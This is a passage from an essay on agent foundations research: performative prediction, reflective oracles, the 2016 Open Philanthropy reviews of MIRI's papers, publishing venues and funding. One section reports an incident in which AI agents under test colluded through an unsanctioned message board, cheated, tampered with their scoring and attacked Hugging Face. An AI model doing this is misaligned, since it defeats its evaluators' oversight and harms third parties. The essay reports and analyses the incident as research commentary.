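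Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, which uses squared error, the number of cars must change by less than one when the forecast changes by one. A stable forecast is not always the most accurate, because another forecast might keep the number of cars nearly constant and could then have a smaller average error. At ICML in 2021, John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic gave conditions under which a learner can find the most accurate model directly. Training an AI system for accuracy could likewise favor forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

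The mathematics of performative prediction is close to that of reflective oracles, since both concern predictions that remain correct after they take effect. MIRI gives the example of someone mapping the future route of a road whose builders check the map and deliberately build elsewhere, so that no single map can be right. A reflective oracle would answer at random, whereas the convergence theorem for performative prediction excludes such builders because it assumes that small changes in a forecast have small effects. That assumption is often reasonable for a bank with thousands of borrowers, but less so for a contest between two agents, where a tiny change in a prediction can reverse an opponent's move.

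### Influence, rediscovery and different questions

| Work | Authors' institutions | Venue | Earlier agent foundations work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyeth and Hutter | University of Waterloo, Google DeepMind, Australian National University | Preprint | Reflective oracles, grain of truth, updateless decision theory |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Google, Google DeepMind, Mila, ETH Zürich, Santa Fe Institute and others | Preprint | *Embedded Agency*, reflective oracles, grain of truth, functional decision theory |
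| Lewandowski and colleagues | University of Alberta, Amii, IDSIA, Google DeepMind | NeurIPS 2025 | *Embedded Agency* |
| Perdomo and colleagues | University of California, Berkeley | ICML 2020 | None |

The two preprints directly continue agent foundations research. Meulemans and colleagues call reflective oracles a landmark construction and build on them, though they also draw on work on equilibrium by economists and philosophers. Hutter is an author of both preprints, and the Google team thanks Wyeth for feedback, so MIRI's ideas reached researchers at Google largely through the small group who study AIXI.

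NeurIPS chose *The World Is Bigger!* as a spotlight, a distinction for a small share of accepted papers. The paper cites *Embedded Agency* for the observation that standard formulations leave out embeddedness, but its question comes from earlier research on continual learning, and its results don't depend on anything MIRI published. Performative prediction is the best example of independent discovery. It grew out of efforts to understand lending, policing and traffic, which led to the idea of self-consistent predictions through statistics and game theory.

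The papers closest to MIRI's problems are therefore still preprints, while those at the large conferences address related questions and offer an algorithm that others can run. Catt and colleagues' work on self-prediction is an exception, but it left open whether its agent has a grain of truth about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues later resolved this question with reflective oracles, as did Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor.

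### When agents could reach their own scoring process

A real case of embeddedness occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks coordinated an attack over several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

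*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

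AIXI's formula already implies this kind of behaviour. It adds up rewards without referring to the task they are meant to measure, so raising the score by tampering counts as much as raising it by doing the work. AIXI would also investigate how the scoring works whenever the information was worth the effort, which fits the motive Greenblatt reports. But AIXI leaves out embeddedness, and people who set exams could have predicted the same behaviour from experience.

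Meulemans and colleagues' theory of embedded agents implies, more specifically, that similar agents may help one another even when each would do better alone, and that they will help less as they become less similar. Consistent with this, some of the July agents gave up their own attempts to benefit the others. Most of the activity also came from a single model, while another, GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for only about 5%. However, the agents could persuade one another through the message board, and their training may have rewarded teamwork, so other explanations also fit the incident.

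Researchers could separate the two by running groups of agents in a sealed environment with the same messages and incentives, varying only whether the agents know that the others run the same model. If the theory applies, agents should sacrifice more for those they know to be copies than for strangers. The theory would still not predict how many of 1,200 agents would join an attack, because its theorems describe where agents end up after unlimited experience, and the investigators' data covered a single week.

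## What academic reviewers said about the work in 2016

Computer scientists outside the field have seldom judged agent foundations research on the record. The best-documented case is from 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to fund four to six more researchers. Its staff found the research hard to assess, partly because much of it doesn't fit within a single academic subfield, so they asked specialists to review it.

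### Who read what

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly good. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more people like them. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which makes a proof assistant reason about its own proofs. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

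Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano of Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Chris Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each of the four written works. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two of these outside reviewers read each paper on logical uncertainty, but only one read the HOL paper, because few people had the right background. These figures add up to seven reviews from eight reviewers, a difference Open Philanthropy does not explain. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed that result. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda. Staff and advisers then discussed the work for a day.

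The outside reviewers assessed whether each paper was sound and new, how hard its results would be for someone else to derive, and whether it improved understanding of reasoning with limited time for deduction. The advisers focused on whether such work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers, all of work that was already public. The reviews of Kosoy's draft and of logical induction stayed private.

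### Technical quality

The outside reviewer of the HOL paper admired it. As far as the reviewer knew, Fallenstein and Kumar were the first to build a general-purpose proof system that could reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though any of them could probably have finished the programming in well under a year. The main gap was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program. They also seemed not to have built the checker that such a program would need to verify proofs inside HOL. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed and reported that Kumar was leading a follow-up, which was slow because HOL itself needed more development.

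*Inductive Coherence* impressed its readers much less. No program can have fully coherent probabilities, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider one that keeps improving its estimates of a statement's probability. They require each estimate to settle eventually, but they also require more. For example, if each statement in a list implies the next, the program's estimates along the list must also settle.

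One reviewer saw no reason to think these were the right requirements, either for describing real decision makers or for helping them. The algorithm's running time is also double-exponential. If stage *n* took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, stage 5 would take about four billion and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. Another reviewer was "not extremely impressed" by the result but thought its importance was partly subjective, and wanted a natural example in which the new algorithm did better than earlier ones. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one. An earlier method of Demski's cannot take the axioms of Peano arithmetic as given, because it treats infinitely many of them as independent and so gives zero probability to all of them being true together.

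The paper on unbounded delays received the harshest outside reviews. It models a forecaster who predicts the results of ever longer computations and so waits ever longer to learn whether each prediction was right. One reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and the other thought a competent graduate student could do so in a day or two.

The more detailed of these reviews identified several gaps in the central proof. At one point the proof uses an inequality of the form

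$$P(X \ge M) \le e^{-bM},$$

where *X* measures how far a forecaster's luck has run and *b* is a positive constant. The inequality holds when *M* is a fixed number, but the paper replaced *M* with a quantity that itself depended on chance. The reviewer showed why this is invalid. If *M* is *X* itself, the left side is always 1, while the right side can be far smaller. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. The final version proves the bound separately for every fixed number of comparisons and adds up the results, much as the reviewer had suggested.

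This reviewer also listed nine earlier papers and theses on delayed feedback, some of which the MIRI paper had missed. Two of the most relevant had appeared at the main machine learning conferences. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, by Joulani, György and Szepesvári, was published at ICML in 2013. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, by Quanrud and Khashabi, was published at NeurIPS in 2015. It showed that the regret of standard algorithms (how much more they lose than the best available expert) grows at most in proportion to √*D*, where *D* is the sum of all the delays. The reviewer said MIRI's paper was wrong to state that Joulani and colleagues assumed bounded delays, but the final version still describes their framework that way.

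However, the earlier theorems do not solve MIRI's problem. If a typical delay is about as long as the whole history so far, then after *T* rounds *D* is roughly proportional to *T*² and √*D* to *T*. The bound then allows the learner to keep losing a constant amount more per round than the best expert. The paper therefore misdescribed the earlier work but did not duplicate it. The paper's other outside reviewer knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays and considered the set-up "pretty novel", so the two specialists disagreed about the literature as well as about how hard the results were.

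### An unfamiliar problem

Some objections arose because MIRI's problem only partly resembled the standard one. The reviewer who found the gaps asked why the paper left out the simplest standard method, the exponentially weighted average forecaster. This method averages the predictions of several experts, giving each a weight of $e^{-\eta L}$, where *L* is the expert's total loss so far and η is a positive constant. Soares replied that the paper's main example was designed to make this method fail.

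In that example, the forecaster predicts one fair coin toss once, a second toss ten times, a third 100 times, and so on. It learns each result only after making all its predictions of that toss. The loss is the squared error, so an expert who always says 50% loses ¼ per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses nothing when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails.

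Suppose the first three tosses are tails. After 111 predictions, the gambler's total loss is 111 and the sensible expert's is 27.75. If the fourth toss is heads, it counts 1,000 times, so the gambler's total stays at 111 while the sensible expert's rises to 277.75. After these results come in, the weighted-average forecaster gives nearly all its weight to the gambler and confidently predicts heads, although the next toss is fair. If there is also a gambler who always predicts tails, the forecaster keeps switching to whichever gambler won the latest toss.

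Giving later predictions less weight fixes this example, but fails if the blocks of repeated predictions grow even faster. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm compares two experts on a prediction only if they made it after learning the result of the last prediction compared. Each toss then counts at most once, and over many tosses the gamblers lose ½ per comparison on average, while the sensible expert loses ¼. But usable comparisons become extremely rare. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that calling their bounds on the speed of learning "weak" would be an understatement.

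The other outside reviewer doubted the example, believing that the sensible expert has no regret on average. That depends on whether one chooses the expert to compare it with before or after the tosses. Either gambler, if chosen in advance, loses 555.5 on average over the four tosses, twice as much as the sensible expert. But whichever gambler matches the fourth toss loses at most 111, so the best expert in hindsight always beats the sensible one by at least 166.75, or 15% of the largest possible loss. The final version of the paper defines regret in hindsight, and by that definition its claim is correct. A similar sequence of growing blocks later appeared in *Logical Induction*, where it limits what anyone can guarantee about calibration.

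Before the review, MIRI shared comments with Open Philanthropy in which Yudkowsky objected to treating difficulty as a sign of quality. He predicted that the techniques that end up in safe AI systems would have simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have invented themselves. He saw hard proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He counted it as progress, for example, to get people to see that nobody knows how to make an AI indifferent to whether its off switch is pressed.

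The reviewers mostly thought that MIRI's definitions did not capture reasoning with limited computing power. One considered it close to "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the problem arises from a lack of it. Soares answered that MIRI was starting from ideals that no computer can run, such as Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and working towards practical methods. By that standard, even a double-exponential algorithm is progress, because a computer could run it in principle.

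### Relevance to AI systems

The advisers doubted the relevance of even the paper with the best technical review. One adviser thought the HOL paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, yet rated it less promising than usual for safety. This adviser expected future systems to use logic when it helps but not to base all their reasoning on proofs. They thought that even an agent that reasoned only by proof might manage with a long finite series of ever stronger theories, or improve only some of its parts while keeping the rest fixed.

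Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it did not help, and that a finite series treats a symptom of the problem without explaining it. He also argued that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate something that fails even in principle. The other adviser who reviewed the paper was also sceptical, but rated it about as promising as other safety research. They found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind other work, but the argument from them to safety considerably stronger.

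Open Philanthropy published only one of the two advisers' reviews of *Inductive Coherence*. That adviser objected that the paper's guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited time. A system that satisfies them could be certain of a falsehood today, as long as it would eventually correct itself. Conversely, a system that misses many patterns might be perfectly safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated. One outside reviewer suspected that no program could determine how close a given estimate is to its final value. Logical induction did not remove this objection, since its guarantees also hold only in the limit.

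The adviser suggested double Q-learning as an example of better research. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, estimates the value of each action and uses the highest estimate, which is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages +0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to value it. If their errors are independent, the average error in this example is zero. The method corrects a known fault in a system that people can run, and researchers had already shown that it improved the performance of deep learning systems.

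Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He thought the real disagreement was about two larger questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. His answer explains why MIRI left double Q-learning to others, but it does not show that theorems about unlimited time would have that effect.

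The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036. Some still thought a version of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if someone pursued it well.

### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares gave Open Philanthropy his probabilities for how the outside reviewers would react. He warned that he had not thought very hard about these numbers.

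| Work | Soares's forecast: good / "meh" / bad | Outside reviewers' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% / 65% / 25% | Favourable (one review) |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed (two reviews) |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unimpressed (two reviews) |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Negative (two reviews) |

He foresaw many of the complaints. He expected readers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct but to be unsure how difficult it was and what it was for. He expected readers of the delays paper to ask why it did not use the standard simplifications. However, he gave the favourable review of the HOL paper only a 10% chance, and he wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

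MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, a lukewarm review is almost no evidence either way, but funders also have no quick outside check on the research. A critic commenting on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post found this hard to accept from an organisation that spent about $2 million a year. The prediction does not weaken specific criticisms, such as an invalid step in a proof or a misdescribed paper, because anyone can check those without sharing MIRI's views about AI.

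The sample was too small and too narrow to measure the whole field's quality. It covered logical uncertainty and self-trust but not decision theory or agents that are part of their environment. According to a reply in the same discussion, MIRI had sent Open Philanthropy only one paper written for academic publication, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, and Open Philanthropy left it out. Soares gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good reception, and UAI published it the same year.

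The HOL paper was also the only one of the four written works that a conference had already published. Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, so the paper came partly from within the community that judged it. This may have helped, but one favourable review is not enough to tell. The review does show that specialists could respect work from this agenda when it met the standards of an existing discipline.

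### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second judgment "particularly tentative". It compared all the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. Even the critic of MIRI's fundraising thought this comparison harsh, because the papers reviewed were only a selection of MIRI's work.

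Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year. It made the grant partly because its own assessment might be wrong, since so few people were qualified to judge the research. It also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in AI safety, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. But it worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience with machine learning, and it believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

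When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable, but it disagreed about whether the work would lead anywhere. *Inductive Coherence* offered a way to respect logical relationships between statements, and the delays paper offered a way to learn from observed patterns. The obvious methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and MIRI's attempt to combine their advantages had led directly to logical induction. One reviewer had predicted that the delays paper would not lead to significant future work, but it had already contributed to that result, the field's best-known theorem. The reviewers had not seen the theorem, and most had not seen the companion paper, so they had little chance of foreseeing this.

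In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

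One enthusiastic expert is no more representative than a few unimpressed ones, and on balance the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for such a chance while expecting the work to fail. The critic of the 2016 fundraising had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would rate MIRI's research more favourably, and lost. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million over two years and wrote that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before.

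## Why few papers are submitted to machine learning conferences or accepted there

Agent foundations researchers submit very few papers to machine learning conferences, so the conferences have few to reject. The field is so small that even a full year of its output would make up very little of a conference programme. Its researchers have also had reasons to publish elsewhere or not at all. There is much better evidence for these reasons than for conferences rejecting their work.

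### Why researchers do not submit

In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing its research by default. Soares explained the policy in the same update that introduced the idea of deconfusion. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Soares feared that a clearer understanding of intelligence would also help others build more capable systems before anyone knew how to align them. He also wanted researchers to follow ideas without first asking whether each was safe to share, and to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders.

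This policy explains little of the gap. Six of the field's best-known works, from *Tiling Agents* to *Functional Decision Theory*, came out before 2018, and none appeared at a central machine learning venue. MIRI also kept releasing some agent foundations research. In 2021, for example, Garrabrant published preprints on finite factored sets and, with two co-authors, on Cartesian frames, which describe the boundary between an agent and its environment.

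Forum posts are quicker than conference papers and reach the readers these researchers care about most. If a paper had an independent one-in-four chance of acceptance each time, about the average rate at NeurIPS, it would need four submissions on average. With three large conferences a year, that would take more than a year. Young academics accept the delay because universities consider conference papers when hiring, but researchers who live on grants from LessWrong readers have less to gain from them.

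Some researchers also doubt that peer review would improve their work. In an Alignment Forum discussion several years ago about a possible alignment journal, a commenter who had published several physics papers recalled that the only useful thing referees had ever done was point out a typo in an equation. Others relied on private comments on shared drafts, which can be thorough but leave later readers with no record that anyone checked the work.

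The choice of subject adds to the problem. People worried about AI often pick a topic because universities neglect it, as Soares and Fallenstein did when they looked for "uncrowded" problems. Another commenter in the same discussion saw a paradox in the journal having to give academic prestige to work that people had chosen partly because it had none.

### What conference reviewers look for

The large conferences do accept alignment research. At NeurIPS in December 2025, the tutorial *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) had sections on learning from human feedback, representing diverse values, and evaluating and overseeing AI systems. Yoshua Bengio argued for an AI system designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. None of the tutorial's section titles mentions any of the four agent foundations problems.

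The conferences' written rules allow theoretical papers. In 2025, NeurIPS asked reviewers whether theoretical analysis or experimental results supported a paper's claims, so a proof could be enough. ICML's call for papers listed decision theory among its theoretical topics. But NeurIPS reviewers also had to judge whether others were likely to use or build on the results. A reviewer who has never met anyone working on logical uncertainty could reasonably answer no, even if every proof is correct.

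The founders of the Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026, argue that machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities at the expense of long-term understanding and often fail to support research that goes beyond conventional computer science. They describe the reviewers as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". These criticisms are plausible, but the founders give no acceptance rates and were making the case for an alternative.

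The conferences do accept papers that are mainly mathematical, such as one by Bell and colleagues on Newcomb-like environments, so the lack of experiments is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented another at ICML in 2025, showing that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world. Referees already know how to judge such work. In bandit theory, for example, if one algorithm's regret grows like √*N* over *N* rounds and another's grows like *N*, any learning theorist can see that the first is better.

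Decision theorists have no comparable score, because supporters of rival theories define success differently. A conference reviewer would have to judge a paper's standard of success as well as its proof. I think this explains the small number of papers better than a general dislike of theory would, because the conferences accept plenty of theory whose standards are settled.

There is little public evidence of rejections. ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, but nobody seems to have searched them systematically for papers on the four problems. The best-documented rejection was by a philosophy journal, which turned down *Functional Decision Theory* after Schwarz had recommended major revisions. In the earlier discussion of a journal, one researcher said that work like logical induction was very hard to publish at the main AI venues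 and that authors felt pressure to choose more conventional topics. The researcher knew the field, but this account does not show how many papers the conferences received or why they rejected any.

### How a shortage of authors becomes a shortage of reviewers

Large conferences receive their papers all at once and recruit many of their reviewers from the authors. This works well for a popular subject like reinforcement learning, where thousands of papers bring in thousands of people who can review them. But if researchers in a small field rarely submit, hardly any reviewers know their literature.

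Suppose that 30 of a conference's 20,000 reviewers know the work on logical uncertainty. If the organisers assigned four reviewers to each paper at random, only about one paper in 170 on the subject would get even one of the 30. Real conferences do much better because they match papers to reviewers with software and ask reviewers what they would like to read. But the small number of experts still limits how well papers can be matched, and unsuitable reviews give authors another reason not to submit the following year.

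According to the researcher who complained about logical induction, several AI conferences had introduced keywords for safety papers, and people whose papers were accepted later became reviewers under those keywords. The researcher expected safety papers to get neutral or even mildly sympathetic reviewers on average. Agent foundations researchers would benefit in the same way only if enough of them submitted papers.

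The shortage of suitable reviewers affects other machine learning researchers too. In October, the organisers of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of an annual conference on reinforcement learning, announced that they would accept submissions year-round instead of reviewing them in a single yearly batch. They explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, it can end up choosing them more for availability than expertise, and that a fixed decision date sometimes leaves too little time to treat a paper fairly. If this happens in one of machine learning's largest subjects, reviewers could misjudge agent foundations papers without being prejudiced against them.

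### Paying reviewers for the ILIAD proceedings

To find reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, its 2025 conference, Iliad offered $200 for a useful review and another $200 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn a further $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary describing the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and the readers it would suit. Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, and the total cost was around $850 a paper.

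One accepted paper, Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, is about reflective stability, specifically when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would choose not to modify itself. Earlier proofs by Demski and colleagues needed strong assumptions. In the new paper, the agent's separate decision points can communicate, so it can coordinate its choices without rewriting itself. Demski proves that in certain fair problems the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it is confident that it will follow its own advice. He then gives conditions under which this confidence is self-fulfilling.

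Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed the paper, wrote that readers who expect new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", because the main achievement is to make concepts precise. He also noted that the agent's instances must be able to recognise one another, and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. A reviewer at a machine learning conference could have listed each of these points as a reason to reject the paper. Herrmann thought that an agreed definition of a fair decision problem might allow progress on comparing decision theories, since many existing comparisons assume an answer to the question in dispute.

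Herrmann was unusually well qualified to judge the paper because he was one of Garrabrant's co-authors on Cartesian frames, which Demski's formalism draws on. A large conference probably would not have found him. But his connection to the work also shows how few people can review such papers, and a favourable report from a contributor to the same research programme will persuade outsiders less than one from someone unconnected to it.

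Another paper in the proceedings, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, is closer to ordinary machine learning. They show that a very wide neural network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies, averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Such networks can serve as a baseline for what chance alone produces. If a network has ten outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten are negative for about one input in 1,024. The chance that this never happens in 10,000 independent trials is about one in 17,500. Dunbar and Aaronson conjecture that if a network has a rare property of this kind for every input, it has a structure that concisely explains why. Their work continues the Alignment Research Center's search for ways to reason about mathematical facts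 without full proofs. An anonymous reviewer called the theorem a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results.

The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the public summaries, but this rarely happened. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. When the organisers described the experiment, they had not yet sent the payments or surveyed the participants. They also could not separate the effect of payment from the effect of the conference deadline, so the proceedings are weak evidence that payment speeds up reviews.

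### A journal with the opposite entry requirement

The Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment and shares organisers with Iliad. It first considered only papers its editors had invited, then opened submissions to everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Most machine learning papers show that a method works on particular models and benchmarks, but the journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They invite theorems, impossibility proofs, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. They decline to review benchmark papers and papers that justify a training method mainly by its performance. The journal's topics include "decision theory, game theory, and agent foundations".

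The journal requires authors to post a preprint on one of several standard servers first, so they will have to turn a forum post into a proper paper. Besides being correct, a paper should improve people's understanding of intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at that moment.

The founders expected to pay reviewers between about $500 and $2,000. In one proposed scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with $100 for each week saved before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and accompanied by the summary, would earn

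$$2 \times (100 + 20 \times 20) + 2 \times 100 + 300 = 1{,}500 \text{ dollars.}$$

The founders considered about $3,000 a paper reasonable, given their estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Some of the people best placed to review alignment papers, including most government researchers and some foreign students, cannot take the money. The founders offer to donate these reviewers' fees to charity instead, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

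Eight senior editors make the journal's scholarly decisions. Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, is the closest to the original agenda. The others include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, who also leads a reinforcement learning team at Google DeepMind. Hutter, Christiano, Conitzer and Scott Aaronson are among the seven advisers. This board can probably find people who understand logical induction or AIXI, and its members from large universities and companies give the journal some standing outside the LessWrong community.

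In autumn 2026 the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review, none of them squarely about one of the four problems:

- *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* comes closest, because it concerns what an agent must know about its environment. It extends the ICML theorem by Richens and colleagues to agents that see only part of their world and choose some actions at random.
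- *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies agents that pass an idealised form of alignment training and then optimise too hard for a slightly wrong goal. It recommends designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.
- *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* surveys the weaknesses of more than 20 proposed ways to control superintelligent AI.
- *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* asks when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another system's actions, even if none of them shares its owner's goals.

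The last paper shows what kind of theorem the journal attracts. Suppose a robot's owner values speed and safety equally, and two reviewers judge the robot's plans, one caring only about speed and the other only about safety. Neither has the owner's goals, but any plan that both consider an improvement is also an improvement for the owner. If the panel is to approve a plan despite one objection, this must remain true when any one reviewer is removed. Two reviewers of each kind would be enough, because removing one would still leave a reviewer for each concern. The paper generalises this condition to larger panels and longer sequences of actions, and tests it with existing models.

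At that point, the four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed, even though the journal was created to solve the reviewer shortage. It had only just opened, and it lets researchers volunteer to review particular papers, so the remaining places may have filled later.

### Doubts about the journal

As soon as the founders announced the journal, readers questioned its scope. One argued that the most important questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would publish speculative work whose ideas the author had not settled. An editor replied that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective standards. The scope the editors later adopted includes moral philosophy, but they ask for conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Much of the exploratory writing on the forums would fail that test.

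Another reader thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a better name for the subject, since much of the research is not about giving AI systems human values. The name matters because a logician might never think to send a theorem about self-trust to a journal with "alignment" in its title, and a university might not know which department should give credit for it.

The most serious objection, which several people raised in the earlier forum discussion, was that a separate journal might further isolate safety researchers from mainstream machine learning. They worried that universities would give a new, narrow journal little weight and that authors might send it only papers that conferences had rejected. One participant had heard safety researchers describe an existing journal on artificial general intelligence this way. The Alignment Journal's board and paid reviews may protect it from that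 reputation. However, its rules allow papers that have already appeared at a conference only if the authors have substantially extended them, so many authors will have to choose between the two audiences.

### Where universities and governments have helped

Public funding for mathematical work on alignment has increased, but little of it clearly supports work on the four problems. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities as partners. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded about one in 13. The grants total £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, or about £450,000 per project.

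UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that the institute wrote separate research questions for each discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. A mathematician or economist could therefore apply without first becoming a machine learning researcher, which MIRI had hoped to make possible in 2013. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* adds that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates.

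AISI describes three of the 60 projects in detail, and none is an agent foundations project in MIRI's sense. Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building a system that proposes and checks hypotheses. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and limits on memory could shape an AI system's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. The support may also be hard to sustain, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* warns that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

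RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, makes an argument much like MIRI's, but its founders come from a more established field. Shafi Goldwasser, who shared a Turing Award, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan are cryptographers, and Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute with them. They point out that people broke and patched encryption schemes for centuries until researchers defined security precisely and built methods that provably met the definition. They want to do the same for superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein used Shannon's ideal chess player to make a similar point, but cryptography is the stronger precedent, because its definitions led to systems that billions of people use.

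CoRe Safe AI at Carnegie Mellon University studies concepts that might matter for future systems while taking account of current ones. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, reviewed MIRI in 2016 under the name Open Philanthropy. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* describes a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania for autumn 2026 that covers voting theory, calibrated prediction, debate between AI systems, and competition between AI providers. *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course run by Fields Academy, part of a mathematics institute in Toronto, devotes one week to agency and decision theory. It also recommends teaching materials from Iliad's month-long course, so some of the field's ideas now reach mathematics students directly.

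The table compares the four problems with the topics these initiatives list. "Related" means that a topic overlaps with a problem but does not address it directly.

| Initiative | Logical uncertainty | Reflective stability | Newcomb-like problems | Embedded agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Journal | Eligible as agent foundations | Eligible; scope mentions self-improving systems | Eligible as decision theory | Eligible as agent foundations |
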